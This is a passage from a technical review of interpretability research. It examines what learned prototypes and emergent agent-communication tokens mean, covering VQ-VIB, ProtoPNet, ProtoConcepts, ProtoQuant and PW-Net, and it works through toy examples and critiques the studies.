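The instructions also complicate the result because they gave the largest advantage to the VQ-VIB-C group, which did best. Participants were told to look for a display that can represent the required categories and "has the fewest representations" while still distinguishing them, and two worked examples explained how to apply this rule. The rule suits VQ-VIB-C, where the number of prototypes falls as the model compresses. It is of little use for VQ-VIB-N, where the number hardly changes, or for an error curve, which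 shows no prototypes to count.

Peng and colleagues argue that participants didn't simply count prototypes. The first task and the arbitrary one both have three groups, so anyone who looked for the smallest number of prototypes above three would have given the same answer to both and got the arbitrary one wrong, but 90 percent of participants got it right. This is a good argument that people used the pictures to check which garments were separate. It doesn't show that they would have preferred a simpler encoder without being told to. A group that saw the same prototypes without the instruction would have tested that, and a group that saw only the number of prototypes in use would have shown how much the pictures added.

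The study also does not show whether participants noticed what the merged prototypes contained. One of the worked examples taught them to reject an encoder that merges garments from different groups. If the best encoder for the first task had already merged dresses with tops, participants who noticed this would have had a reason to choose a more complex one. The study would have counted that choice as wrong.

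## What do prototype messages between agents mean?

To study a prototype that one agent sends to another, an analyst can record what the speaker observes when it sends the prototype and what the listener does after receiving it. Training rewards the agents only for completing a task, so neither record has to match a human concept.

### A reference game with learnable tokens

Researchers often study agents' messages with a reference game. The speaker sees a target, such as a photograph of a dog, and sends a message. The listener sees the target next to one or more distractors and has to pick it out. Both agents receive the same reward, and nobody tells them what any message should mean.

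In the 2021 design by Tucker and colleagues, the speaker sends one row of a trainable matrix as its message, or token. It scores every row, adds random noise to the scores, and picks the row with the highest total. Suppose the rows are (0.9, 0.1), (0.8, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.9), and their totals are 1.2, 0.4 and 2.1. The speaker then sends the listener the third row, (0.1, 0.9). Because training can move the rows, two tokens can end up close together, as the first two are here.

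An agent with one-hot tokens would send (0, 0, 1) instead, and any two such tokens are a squared distance of 2 apart.

Tucker and colleagues argue that one-hot tokens are the best choice only under narrow conditions. There must be as many tokens as numbers in each token, all tokens must be equally common, all mistakes must be equally serious, and the channel must add the same amount of Gaussian noise to every number. The best tokens are then those with the largest total squared distance between pairs, with every number between 0 and 1.

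Even under these conditions, that criterion favours one-hot tokens only in vocabularies of up to three. Four one-hot tokens form six pairs, each with a squared distance of 2, for a total of 12. The tokens (0,0,0,0), (1,1,1,0), (1,1,0,1) and (0,0,1,1) have a total of 16, and every pair has a squared distance of at least 2. Learnable tokens can therefore withstand noise better just because they are farther apart, whatever they mean.

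### Nearby tokens for nearby places

Tucker and colleagues tested the tokens in a simple two-dimensional world. The speaker knows which landmark is the target, and the listener has to move there. The reward is negative and gets worse with the listener's distance from the target. These are median rewards over five runs:

| Landmarks | Numbers per token | Noise level | Learnable tokens | One-hot tokens |
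|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three, equally likely | 9 | 0.9 | −124 | −201 |
| Three, one of them rare | 9 | 0.9 | −100 | −136 |
| Nine | 3 | none | −60 | −96 |
| Nine | 9 | none | −65 | −66 |
| Nine | 9 | 0.5 | −100 | −132 |

With three landmarks, the learned tokens spread into distant corners of the nine-dimensional space. Three tokens of nine numbers can all be a squared distance of 6 apart, three times the squared distance between one-hot tokens. This advantage over one-hot tokens is unrelated to similarity in meaning.

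The nine landmarks form three clusters of three, and confusing landmarks within a cluster reduces the reward less than confusing landmarks from different clusters. In the noisy version, the tokens for landmarks in the same cluster moved close together, which left more room between the clusters. The listener then confused landmarks within a cluster more often but rarely went to the wrong cluster. The reward of −100 was close to the −96 that one-hot agents earned with only three tokens for the nine landmarks. An analyst who counted tokens would find nine, although the listener could reliably act on only about three meanings.

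In another version, with landmarks in random places, Tucker and colleagues replaced the message with a point partway between two learned tokens. The listener often went to a point partway between the places it would have gone for each token. This is good evidence that the listener uses the distances between tokens, because the researchers changed the message and observed the effect. However, the agents did no better at the task than agents with one-hot tokens, scoring −113.6 against −111.8.

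### Human listeners

People can also use these distances. Tucker and colleagues trained agents on photographs of six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. Each token was two numbers, so it could be plotted as a point on a flat map. They labelled eight of the ten points in English and showed participants one of the other two without a label. Participants then chose between two photographs, one from each of the unlabelled classes. They were right 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

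The choice was always between an animal and a vehicle, so participants only had to judge which group the new point belonged to. The game's reward also encouraged that grouping, because a listener that confused two animals still earned 0.75 of the full reward, while one that confused an animal with a vehicle earned nothing. The result shows that people can read the map's broad layout, but it doesn't show that they could tell a cat's token from a dog's.

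To test the other direction, the researchers fixed the agents' tokens in advance, using a language model's vectors for the English class names. Given descriptions written by people, listeners trained this way chose the right image 70 percent of the time for familiar classes, but only 56 percent for two classes they had never seen. The similarities between these tokens came from English, so this experiment provides little evidence about what agents' own tokens mean.

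### A grid and a traffic junction

Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*, inspected tokens by mapping the places the speaker observed when it sent each one. In one task, a lost child has to tell its parent where it is on a 9-by-9 grid. The agents used only nine prototypes for the 81 cells, and each prototype covered its own patch of the grid.

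Prototypes that were close together tended to refer to nearby patches. The researchers measured this with r², the share of the variation in one quantity explained by a straight-line fit to another. The r² between token distance and grid distance was about 0.5, compared with 0 for one-hot tokens. They call the relationship tight, but it leaves about half of the variation unexplained.

Next, 76 people played the game with an agent, taking each role in turn. Half used prototypes arranged on a map by similarity, and the other half used one-hot tokens in the same layout but with the meanings shuffled. Teams with prototypes needed 12.74 steps on average, compared with 13.64 for the others. The benefit was clear only when the person was the child and had to choose a token to send. The shuffled map could mislead people about which tokens were related, so it may account for part of the gap.

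The tokens were harder to interpret in a traffic task, where up to ten cars cross a junction without seeing each other. One prototype often covered several locations, because the agents tended to use the same message for much of a lane. They also sent the same prototype whether they were about to drive on or brake. The agents have a memory and announce themselves when they enter, so what a listener learns from a later token depends on the messages it has already received.

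Some tokens carried no information. Karten and colleagues call these null prototypes and estimate that at least 30 percent of messages were unnecessary. Agents they trained to send only about 26 percent of possible messages still got through the medium-difficulty junction 93.1 percent of the time, compared with 95.9 percent for agents that always communicated. On a map of locations, a null prototype would look like one that stands for many concepts, even though it stands for none.

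### Colour names, and three pressures on a vocabulary

People understand "blue" whether they have to avoid a blue box or find a blue cup. A vocabulary that agents develop for one task may not be so general. In 2022, Tucker and colleagues tried to address this with VQ-VIB, the design that Peng and colleagues later compressed under the name VQ-VIB-N. Its training balances three quantities:

maximise λ_U × utility − λ_I × reconstruction error − λ_C × complexity

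Utility is success at the task. A low reconstruction error means the message is informative, because a decoder can use it to rebuild what the speaker saw, whatever the task. The designer chooses each weight λ.

In an invented example, four equally common colours lie at positions 0, 1, 9 and 10 on a scale. The listener has to tell the target from one of the other three colours, and guesses if both have the same name.

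| Names | Correct choices | Reconstruction error | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One name for all four | 50% | 20.5 | 0 bits |
| {0, 1} and {9, 10} | 83% | 0.25 | 1 bit |
| {0, 10} and {1, 9} | 83% | 20.5 | 1 bit |
| Four names | 100% | 0 | 2 bits |

The second and third vocabularies have equal utility and complexity, so no weighting of those two terms could favour the sensible one, but any positive weight on reconstruction would favour it.

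Tucker and colleagues ran the experiment on colours from a survey of colour naming in 110 languages. As they raised the penalty on complexity, neighbouring categories such as yellow and orange merged. At each level of complexity, the agents' vocabularies were nearly as informative as theoretically possible. Earlier research had found the same of human colour vocabularies.

The researchers also looked for the agent whose colour categories best matched each human language. They needed agents trained under different complexity penalties to find good matches for all the languages, which supports the idea that human colour vocabularies differ partly in complexity. But choosing the best of many agents for each language makes the resemblance look closer than it would with any one agent.

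Distances between VQ-VIB's tokens closely followed distances between colours, with an r² of 0.97. One-hot tokens reached 0.76, which is surprisingly high for vectors that are all equally far apart. The calculation may have included pairs of colours with the same token, which have a token distance of zero, and this would explain the high value. Karten and colleagues reported an r² of 0 for one-hot tokens, which suggests that they compared only different tokens, so the r² values from the two studies may not be comparable.

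### Why reconstruction favours consistent meanings

The tie between the two invented vocabularies is an example of a general result. *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues, 2024) calls a set of messages semantically consistent if two inputs that share a message are, on average, more alike than two inputs picked at random. It compares a discrimination game, in which the listener picks the target from a set of candidates, with a reconstruction game, in which the listener rebuilds the target.

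In the reconstruction game, the listener's best response to a message is the average of all inputs that share it, as with a decoded codebook prototype. The remaining error is the variance among inputs that share a message, so the speaker reduces it by giving similar inputs the same message. Ben Zion and colleagues prove that every optimal solution to this game is consistent, as long as the speaker can produce at least one consistent solution.

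In the discrimination game, the best listener rules out every candidate for which the speaker would have sent a different message. It has to guess only if a distractor shares the target's message. With one distractor drawn at random, the speaker therefore has to minimise

Σ P(m)²

where P(m) is the share of inputs that receive message m. For a fixed number of messages, this is smallest when all of them are equally common. The formula doesn't depend on which inputs share a message, so a speaker could group them at random and still be optimal.

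The proof assumes a listener that can learn any mapping, however arbitrary, and real networks have more trouble with arbitrary mappings. The experiments suggest that this matters. Ben Zion and colleagues trained agents to send four symbols from a vocabulary of ten, and compared the variance within messages with what it would be if they shuffled the inputs among the same messages:

| Images and game | Variance within messages | After shuffling | Reduction | Accuracy with 40 distractors |
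|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes, reconstruction | 1,334 | 2,555 | 48% | 32% |
| Coloured shapes, discrimination | 2,280 | 2,794 | 18% | 62% |
| Handwritten digits, reconstruction | 372 | 1,030 | 64% | 88% |
| Handwritten digits, discrimination | 1,226 | 1,785 | 31% | 79% |

Discrimination produced less consistent messages, but they were not arbitrary. On the shapes, the agents that used them were almost twice as accurate.

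Consistency is also a weak requirement, because any reduction in variance satisfies it. It relies on distances between inputs, and distances between raw pixels are a poor guide to meaning.

### One symbol, several meanings

Consistent messages can still be ambiguous. In *Emergent Communication with Attention*, Ri, Ueda and Naradowsky (2023) studied what individual symbols mean. Their agents play a reference game with images that each contain two items of clothing from ten classes, and each message has two symbols from a vocabulary of 20. As with prototypes, the question is what each symbol stands for, although these symbols aren't prototypes that the speaker finds by distance.

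For each symbol, the speaker computes attention weights, which determine how much each region of the image contributes to the choice of symbol. Ri and colleagues linked a symbol to an item if the centre of the weights fell on that item. In one pair of agents, they found three patterns:

- Some symbols always went with one class.
- Others went with several classes. One covered pullovers, coats and shirts, and another covered sandals, sneakers and boots.
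- A few, which they call "gibberish", had weights that didn't settle on any region.

Ri and colleagues point to the visual similarity of the items to explain why three tops shared one symbol. A shortage of symbols doesn't explain it, because the agents had twice as many symbols as classes. A person could reasonably call the groups "top" and "shoe", and they resemble the group of tops that merged onto one prototype in Peng and colleagues' clothing model.

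Ri and colleagues attribute the gibberish symbols to failed training. When a message contained one, the listener found the target among 45 candidates 27.7 percent of the time, compared with 45.3 percent overall. But if the gibberish symbol meant nothing and the other symbol identified one item perfectly, nine candidates would remain, and guessing among them would succeed only 11 percent of the time. The gibberish symbols therefore probably carried some information that didn't show up in the attention weights.

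Attention weights are limited evidence of what a symbol means. Ri and colleagues note that researchers disagree about how much such weights explain a network's output. Weights on a shirt show where the speaker took its information from, but the symbol could still stand for the sleeves, the outline or the brightness.

In *Emergence of hierarchical reference systems in multi-agent communication*, Ohmer, Duda and Bruni (2022) reached a seemingly opposite result. Their speaker receives a list of attributes, such as red, dotted and circular, and is told which ones matter. It may have to communicate "red dotted circle" in one round and only "circle" in the next.

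They used two scores to separate synonyms from ambiguity. For concepts C and messages M, the scores are

consistency = 1 − H(M|C)/H(M)

effectiveness = 1 − H(C|M)/H(C)

Using several messages for one concept lowers consistency but not effectiveness, which falls when one message stands for several concepts. Suppose that circles and squares are equally common, and that the speaker uses messages A and B equally often for circles and always uses C for squares. H(M) is 1.5 bits and H(M|C) is 0.5 bits, so consistency is 0.67. Effectiveness is 1, because each message is used for only one concept.

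Ohmer and colleagues found this pattern in their agents. The languages had synonyms, mostly for abstract concepts such as "circle", but no messages with several meanings.

This doesn't contradict Ri and colleagues, who examined single symbols, not whole messages. Two ambiguous symbols can form an unambiguous message, much as "light" has several meanings but "light blue" has only one. Ohmer and colleagues' agents also had little need to reuse messages. Four attributes of eight values each give about 6,560 concepts, while 27 symbols in up to four positions allow more than 530,000 messages.

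Some of the agents' symbols seemed to mean that an attribute didn't matter. Such a symbol appears with objects of every colour and shape, so a chart of those objects would make it look mixed, even though it has a single function in the message.

### Matching tokens to concepts

*Concept-Best-Matching* (Carmeli, Belinkov and Meir, 2024) compares tokens with human concepts directly. In its game, the speaker sees several targets that share a property, such as being red, and the listener has to find all the objects with that property. The method counts how often each token occurs with each concept. An algorithm then pairs tokens with concepts so that no token or concept is in more than one pair and the pairs cover as many occurrences as possible.

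Suppose that agents play 100 rounds with one-token messages, and that each of four concepts comes up 25 times. The best pairs are in bold:

| | Red | Blue | Triangle | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | **25** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Token B | 0 | **15** | 0 | 0 |
| Token C | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Token D | 0 | 0 | **25** | 25 |

The pairs cover 65 of the 100 occurrences, so the match score is 0.65. Token C is a paraphrase, a second word for blue, and accounts for another 0.10. The remaining 0.25 is ambiguity, because token D also stands for squares, which have no other token. The algorithm could equally have paired D with squares.

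Like class purity, the score depends on which labels are available. Token D counts as ambiguous under these labels, but it might have a single meaning, "has corners", which is missing from the list.

In a game with 17 concepts for shapes, colours and positions, agents that used one-hot tokens classified 84 percent of objects correctly, where guessing would give 50 percent. They used only 11 tokens and had a match score of 0.62 and an ambiguity of 0.37. In a harder game with 50 concepts and up to four per message, agents that used strings of zeros and ones reached 77 percent accuracy but a match score of only 0.23.

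More recent work shows that tokens can match concepts almost perfectly if training isolates the concepts first. *CTD* (Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov, 2026) uses a codebook and two stages of training. In the first stage, all the targets in a round share exactly one concept. For example, if the targets are a blue circle and a blue square, the speaker only has to communicate "blue". In the second stage, the speaker describes an object with several codebook vectors at once, such as those for "blue" and "triangle".

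| Dataset | Accuracy, second stage only | Match score | Accuracy, both stages | Match score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract objects with five attributes | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Coloured shapes | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Pairs of handwritten digits | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| QR codes | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.17 |

On the first two datasets, agents that had completed only the first stage already had perfect match scores for combinations of concepts. But when the first stage used one target per round instead of two, the tokens' match with the concepts was nearly random.

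The designers supplied much of this structure. They chose which concept each round isolated, gave the codebook as many vectors as there were concepts, and set each message's length to the number of concepts in it. Results were weaker on everyday photographs. The experiment shows that a codebook can hold one concept per prototype, but it doesn't show that agents would find those concepts by themselves.

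### Why success at the task is not enough

The QR codes in the last row encode the same kind of attributes as the abstract objects, but as black and white squares. The agents identified 98 percent of them correctly with tokens that barely matched the attributes, so they could tell the images apart without decoding them.

In an extreme case from Carmeli and colleagues' 2024 experiments, agents sent four words per message, each a string of 64 zeros and ones. They reached 99.1 percent accuracy on the coloured shapes. In 1,000 test rounds, the speaker sent 1,000 different messages containing 3,899 different words, although there were only 17 concepts to express. The published score for the match between words and concepts is 0.001, while the counts behind it give about 0.01. Either value means almost no match.

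Even this doesn't prove that the words were meaningless, because the method treats two strings that differ in a single digit as unrelated words. If the agents used groups of similar strings for the same concept, the score would not reflect this. An analyst would also have to compare the distances between words, as Tucker and colleagues did for colours.

Ben Zion and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment in which agents trained on a discrimination game then played it very well with images of random noise. Noise contains no objects such as dogs or shirts, so the messages must have relied on other differences, perhaps patterns of brightness.

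A listener's correct choice shows only that the message distinguished the target from the distractors in that round. If a speaker sends a token for a blue circle and the distractor is a red square, the listener succeeds whether the token means "blue", "circle" or something about the brightness of the image. Giving the listener the same token with a blue square and a red circle to choose from would separate the first two meanings.

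## Should a prototype be a training example or a learned vector?

People inspecting a prototype often see a training image or a piece of one. In some models, the prototype is exactly the encoding of that image or piece. In others, it is a learned vector near that encoding, and the image only illustrates it. The two displays can look the same even though the models respond differently to the same inputs.

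### Three ways to give a vector a picture

Suppose latent vectors are single numbers and one prototype represents ten images of the same class. Six images show concept A, which could be the male plumage of a bird species, and encode to 0. The other four show concept B, the female plumage, and encode to 1. If training minimises squared distance, the prototype settles at the mean, 0.4, which matches none of the images.

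The simplest way to display this prototype is to show the nearest training example and leave the prototype itself at 0.4. The As are 0.4 away and the Bs are 0.6 away, so the picture shows an A and gives no hint of B.

Projection moves the prototype itself to the nearest example, at 0. The picture now matches the vector exactly, but the model has changed because B's distance from the prototype has grown from 0.6 to 1.

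A decoder also leaves the prototype at 0.4 and generates a picture for that point. The picture may blend A and B or look like neither, depending on how the decoder was trained.

ProtoPNet's similarity formula, with ε = 0.0001, shows how much projection matters:

| Practice | Prototype | Picture | Score for an A | Score for a B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the nearest example | 0.4 | An A | 1.98 | 1.33 |
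| Project | 0 | An A | 9.21 | 0.69 |
| Decode | 0.4 | Generated | 1.98 | 1.33 |

A viewer sees the same A whether or not the model projects the prototype, but projection reduces a B's score from two thirds of an A's to less than a tenth. Retraining the read-out can't restore the old ratio, because the prototype's weight multiplies both scores.

The prototype can also remain mixed after projection. If no other prototype is closer to the Bs, this one is still their best match, and counting its nearest inputs would still give six As and four Bs.

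### When projection preserves predictions

ProtoPNet first trains the encoder and prototypes with fixed read-out weights, then projects the prototypes, then adjusts the read-out. It can repeat this cycle. Chen and colleagues prove that projection won't change the model's prediction for a correctly classified image if four conditions hold:

- Each prototype's closest patch in the image is the same before and after projection.
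- No prototype moves far, relative to its original distance from that patch. Prototypes of the correct class must also start fairly close to their patches.
- Every class has the same number of prototypes, m, and each prototype has a weight of 1 towards its own class and 0 towards all others.
- The correct class leads the runner-up by at least 2m × log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)) points before projection.

The number δ, between 0 and 1, determines how far the prototypes may move. A prototype of the correct class may move at most √(1 + δ) − 1 times its distance from the patch, which is always less than 42 percent of that distance. The distance must be no more than √(1 − δ). Prototypes of other classes may move at most about 20 percent of their distance from the patch.

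The last condition is there because projection can lower the correct class's total by up to m × log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)) and raise a rival's total by the same amount. With ten prototypes per class, the lead has to be between 13.9 and 16.2 points, depending on δ. The red-bellied woodpecker that ProtoPNet identified correctly led the red-cockaded woodpecker by 15.85 points, so even a comfortable win may be near the limit. (That score sheet used trained weights, so the comparison is only a rough one.)

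The required lead is always at least 13.9 points, even if the prototypes hardly move. The theorem is therefore conservative, and many predictions that don't meet its conditions should still stay the same after projection. ProtoPNet doesn't meet all the conditions either, at least at its first projection, when the weights towards other classes are still −0.5.

The mixed prototype in the example fails the condition on movement. For an image of B, the original distance is 0.6, which allows a move of at most 0.17, but projection moves the prototype by 0.4. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing in this case, and it is least useful for prototypes that lie between two groups.

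Chen and colleagues expect the moves to be small because of a loss term called the cluster cost. For each training image, it penalises the distance between the image's closest patch and the nearest prototype of the correct class. But like R₂ in Li and colleagues' model, the cluster cost alone can't ensure that every prototype ends up near real data.

### What an example leaves out

The best argument for training examples is that a person can trace them to their source. Anyone who doubts a patch can open the original photograph, check its label and see the rest of the bird. The patch is also as sharp as the photograph. Chen and colleagues say that dropping the decoder made their network easier to train and improved both its explanations and its accuracy.

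A learned vector can summarise a group better than a training example can. In the example, the total squared distance from the ten images is 2.4 for a prototype at 0.4 and 4 for a prototype at 0. But the learned vector may not match any real example, and a viewer can see it only through a decoder or a stand-in. A training example includes all its accidental details, such as the branch behind the bird.

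Which is better depends partly on what the viewer wants to know. A viewer can see exactly which training example a projected prototype encodes, but that example is a poor guide to which inputs the prototype covers, and viewers probably care more about coverage.

ProtoPNet has a partial safeguard. Chen and colleagues find that a prototype usually represents background when its nearest training patches come from several classes, and they can remove such prototypes automatically. This wouldn't remove the prototype that mixes A and B, because A and B belong to the same class.

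An older proposal keeps real examples as prototypes and also shows exceptions to them. In *Examples Are Not Enough, Learn to Criticize!* (2016), Kim, Khanna and Koyejo argue that people overgeneralise from typical examples, so they should also see "criticisms", which are real cases that the prototypes represent badly. Their method picks the points whose average similarity to the whole dataset differs most from their average similarity to the prototypes.

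If the prototype is an A and similarity is e^(−d²), a B has an average similarity of 0.62 to the ten images but only 0.37 to the prototype. The difference is +0.25, so the prototype under-represents cases like B. For an A, the difference is −0.25, so the prototype over-represents cases like A. Showing a B as a criticism alongside the A prototype would let the viewer see that the ten images also include Bs.

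Kim and colleagues designed criticisms, which are cases that the prototypes represent badly, to help summarise a dataset. Prototypes don't always respond to these cases, so to expose a mixed prototype, an analyst would have to look for criticisms among the inputs that the model assigns to it.

### Prototypes that people choose

Designers can choose the examples themselves instead of leaving the choice to training. *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes* (Kenny, Tucker and Shah, 2023) takes this approach for agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. Its model, PW-Net (prototype-wrapper network), wraps around an already trained agent.

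*Understanding Deep RL agent decisions* (Borzillo, Ragno and Capobianco) describes how PW-Net works. People choose example situations as prototypes for each action, such as braking, and set the read-out weights by hand. PW-Net reuses the agent's encoder and adds a small linear layer for each prototype, which transforms the encoded situation before the comparison. It then applies ProtoPNet's similarity formula and adds up the weighted scores to get the strength of each action. Only the linear layers are trained, to reproduce the original agent's actions.

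Kenny and colleagues report that the wrapped agents performed as well as the originals. In a user study, PW-Net led to better-calibrated trust and better task performance than standard explanation methods or no explanation.

However, picking an example by hand determines only which picture the prototype shows. If the original agent brakes both in sharp bends and after leaving the road, a linear layer can place both situations close to a prototype that shows only a bend. The prototype would then stand for both situations, even though a person chose it to have one clear meaning.

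Borzillo and colleagues tested whether learned prototypes could replace the hand-picked ones. Their model, Shared-PW-Net, starts from cluster centres of the situations in which the agent takes each action. It then trains a shared pool of prototypes, as ProtoPool does, and projects them onto real situations every two epochs after the first ten. They also tried two simpler versions of PW-Net with learned prototypes and weights:

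| Agent | Reward, Car Racing | Reward, Pong |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 218.41 | 11.94 |
| PW-Net, human-chosen prototypes | 218.57 | 10.72 |
| Shared-PW-Net | 219.35 | 13.03 |
| Simpler version, projected regularly | 111.97 | 9.97 |
| Simpler version, projected once at the end | 112.05 | 8.85 |

All the learned prototypes in this table end up as real situations, so the experiment compares ways of choosing examples, not examples with free vectors. The projection schedule hardly affected reward in Car Racing, but it strongly affected how closely the model imitated the original agent. The squared error between their actions was 2.88 with regular projection and 343.80 with a single projection at the end. When prototypes are projected only after training, the other components can't adapt to the change.

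Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, choose the prototypes before training PW-Net. They first train a small network that groups encoded situations by action and learns one representative vector per action. They then replace each vector with the nearest real situation and train PW-Net around these fixed prototypes. In Car Racing, this method earned a reward of 220.91, compared with 220.72 for human-chosen prototypes.

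In their experiment, a version that learned its prototypes jointly with the task earned a reward of only −10.23. They call it PW-Net*, but Borzillo and colleagues use the same name for the simpler version that earned 112.05 in the same game. The two implementations differ, and the large gap in reward suggests that low rewards for learned prototypes depend a lot on how researchers train them.

Other results are also mixed. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Heterogeneous Energy Storage Systems* (2023) reports that prototypes designed with human experience outperformed learned ones. *This State Looks Like That* presents ProtoSAC, which learns prototypes for clusters of situations and mixes the actions attached to them according to similarity. ProtoSAC performed as well as the standard algorithm it builds on.

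Vamshi and Yang also asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how well prototypes from Car Racing represented each action. Ratings for acceleration were similar, but people slightly preferred the human-chosen examples for the other actions. Prototypes chosen by hand seem to show an action somewhat more clearly, but this method only works where people can recognise a good example. Vamshi and Yang consider it impractical for one of their tasks, which has a simulated humanoid with 17 continuous controls and observations that are lists of numbers.

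### ProtoConcepts: a ball instead of a point

A prototype doesn't have to be tied to one example. ProtoConcepts, the method in *This Looks Like Those*, turns each part prototype into a ball, with a learned centre and a learned size. Every patch inside the ball gets the same similarity score:

score = the smaller of log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)) and log((r + 1)/(r + ε))

Here d is the distance between the patch and the centre, and r sets the size of the ball. The formula compares r with a squared distance, so the ball's radius is √r. Outside the ball, the first expression is smaller, so the score falls with distance as in ProtoPNet. Inside the ball, the second expression caps the score. Like ProtoPNet, the model keeps the score of the best-matching patch in each image.

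Because all training patches inside the ball count equally, any of them can illustrate the prototype. The centre therefore doesn't need to be projected onto a training patch and stays where training puts it.

The method adds two loss terms. The top-k cluster loss replaces ProtoPNet's cluster cost. For each training image, it penalises the distance from each of the k nearest prototypes of the correct class to its closest patch in the image, whereas ProtoPNet counts only the nearest prototype. The radius loss is the sum of the squared radii, which keeps the balls compact so that each covers something specific.

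The score is flat inside a ball, so its gradient there is zero and training could not normally adjust the prototype. The method therefore uses a substitute gradient. After training, it discards balls that contain no training patches and retrains the read-out.

An experiment with ProtoPool and 202 balls shows why k matters:

| k | Balls containing a training patch | Accuracy before discarding empty balls | Accuracy after discarding and retraining |
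|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 85.2% | 67.7% |
| 3 | 85 | 85.3% | 83.5% |
| 5 | 108 | 85.5% | 84.4% |
| 10 | 188 | 85.3% | 85.2% |

With k = 1, about three quarters of the balls were empty, meaning their prototypes weren't close to any real patch. Removing those prototypes lowered the model's accuracy by 17.5 percentage points. This is probably the clearest evidence that a learned vector can be useful to a model while matching nothing a person could look at. Whether a ball is empty depends on its size. With k = 10, a starting radius of 4 left only 61 prototypes with pictures, while a starting radius of 5 gave pictures to all 202.

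A high k may also have a drawback that the accuracy figures don't reflect. The ProtoPNet version has ten prototypes per class and uses k = 10, so the loss pulls every prototype of a species towards some patch in every photograph of that species. If males and females look different, this could make a single prototype cover both.

ProtoConcepts is about as accurate as the models it modifies. On bird photographs, ProtoPNet scored 78.0 percent with one encoder and 80.1 percent with another. With balls, it scored 77.9 and 80.7 percent. ProtoPool's best results were 85.5 percent without balls and 85.2 percent with them.

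In a user study, participants saw explanations for the two classes that the model considered most likely and were asked which one it had chosen. Two groups of about 50 people each answered questions about ten images. Those who saw explanations from ProtoConcepts were right 62.1 percent of the time. Those who saw explanations from ProtoPNet were right 51.5 percent of the time, about what random guessing would give. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.003), but it amounts to about one more correct answer in ten.

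The groups also saw explanations from two separately trained models, so the number of pictures wasn't the only difference between them. A study would isolate the effect of the extra pictures by showing some people one picture and others several, all from the same ProtoConcepts model.

### Do several pictures reveal mixing?

The user study doesn't answer this, because participants guessed the model's prediction and were not asked what a prototype stood for. They could have guessed correctly without noticing that a prototype covered two concepts.

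Some of the published pictures suggest mixing. One ball shows mostly birds with yellow heads and black bodies, but also a bird with red and white stripes. *This Looks Like Those* calls this concept "not cohesive" and suggests that an analyst might decide not to trust it. An analyst who saw only a single picture of a yellow head would have had no sign of the mixing.

More often, the extra pictures narrow down what a single picture could mean. For a male ruby-throated hummingbird, ProtoPNet's prototype shows a red throat. The pictures from ProtoConcepts suggest a broader concept that covers the grey head and its transition to the body, with either red or grey on the throat. But the two prototypes come from different models, so the ProtoConcepts pictures don't establish what ProtoPNet's prototype responded to.

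The A and B example shows when several pictures would fail. Suppose that the centre is at 0.4 and the ball extends 0.5 in each direction, so all six As are inside and all four Bs are just outside. An A scores 1.61 and a B scores 1.33, which is 83 percent as much, so the prototype responds to both. But the pictures come only from inside the ball, so every one shows an A, and a viewer would reasonably conclude that the prototype is pure.

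If the ball extends to 0.6, it includes the Bs, and three pictures drawn at random from the ten would include at least one B five times out of six. But if the viewer sees the patches closest to the centre first, the first six pictures are all As. Even a random sample can easily miss a rare concept. If Bs made up 5 percent of the patches in a large ball, ten random pictures would contain no Bs about 60 percent of the time.

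The radius loss makes the first kind of failure more likely. Shrinking the ball's radius from 0.6 to 0.5 removes every B from the display, which makes the pictures more consistent but doesn't change B's score. A designer who judged the balls by how uniform their pictures looked would count this as an improvement.

Several pictures can therefore show that a prototype mixes two concepts, if both concepts lie inside the ball and the sample includes both. Pictures that all show the same concept are much weaker evidence that the prototype is pure.

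*This Looks Like Those* also notes that letting classes share prototypes can bring in good examples of a concept from other classes, but in the researchers' experience it seems to make the concepts less clear.

### ProtoQuant: a codebook shown through examples

*ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) adds a VQ-VAE-style codebook to a part-prototype classifier. It keeps an existing encoder frozen and at first trains only the codebook. It assigns each patch vector to the codebook vector with the most similar direction, and a squared-distance loss moves that codebook vector towards the patch vector. This training uses no class labels.

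In the second stage, the model measures how similar in direction each patch is to every codebook vector. It converts each patch's similarities into probabilities that sum to one, then keeps each vector's highest probability across all patches in the image. A read-out with no negative weights combines these values into class scores.

Janusz and colleagues describe the codebook as grounded in the training data, and they criticise models such as PIP-Net for using prototypes that may not correspond to real patches. But the training they describe has no projection step, so a codebook vector is a learned prototype, and the nearest training patches illustrate it. If A and B shared a codebook vector, minimising squared distance would move it towards 0.4, but the nearest patch would still be an A.

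The probabilities could make the mixture even harder to see. They depend on how similar a patch is to the other codebook vectors, so a B could score almost as high as an A if all the other vectors were much less similar to the B.

The design works on large datasets. On ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes, it reached 77.86 percent accuracy with an encoder that reaches 80.85 percent on its own. With another encoder, it reached 80.13 percent, compared with 80.70 for that encoder alone. In a comparison on birds, it reached 87.6 percent, compared with 88.4 for the encoder alone and 84.3 for PIP-Net with the same type of encoder.

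ProtoQuant is also less sensitive than ProtoPNet to changes outside the part of the image that a prototype highlights. Such changes lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points for ProtoPNet and 1.73 for ProtoQuant. Janusz and colleagues credit both the frozen encoder and the codebook, and the two models use different encoders, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the codebook.

These scores depend on using many prototypes. With 3,000 codebook vectors for 200 bird species, ProtoQuant was 87.76 percent accurate. When Janusz and colleagues limited each species to its ten most heavily weighted vectors, accuracy fell to 67.21 percent. Further training raised it to 86.07 percent, with 1,498 vectors left in the codebook.

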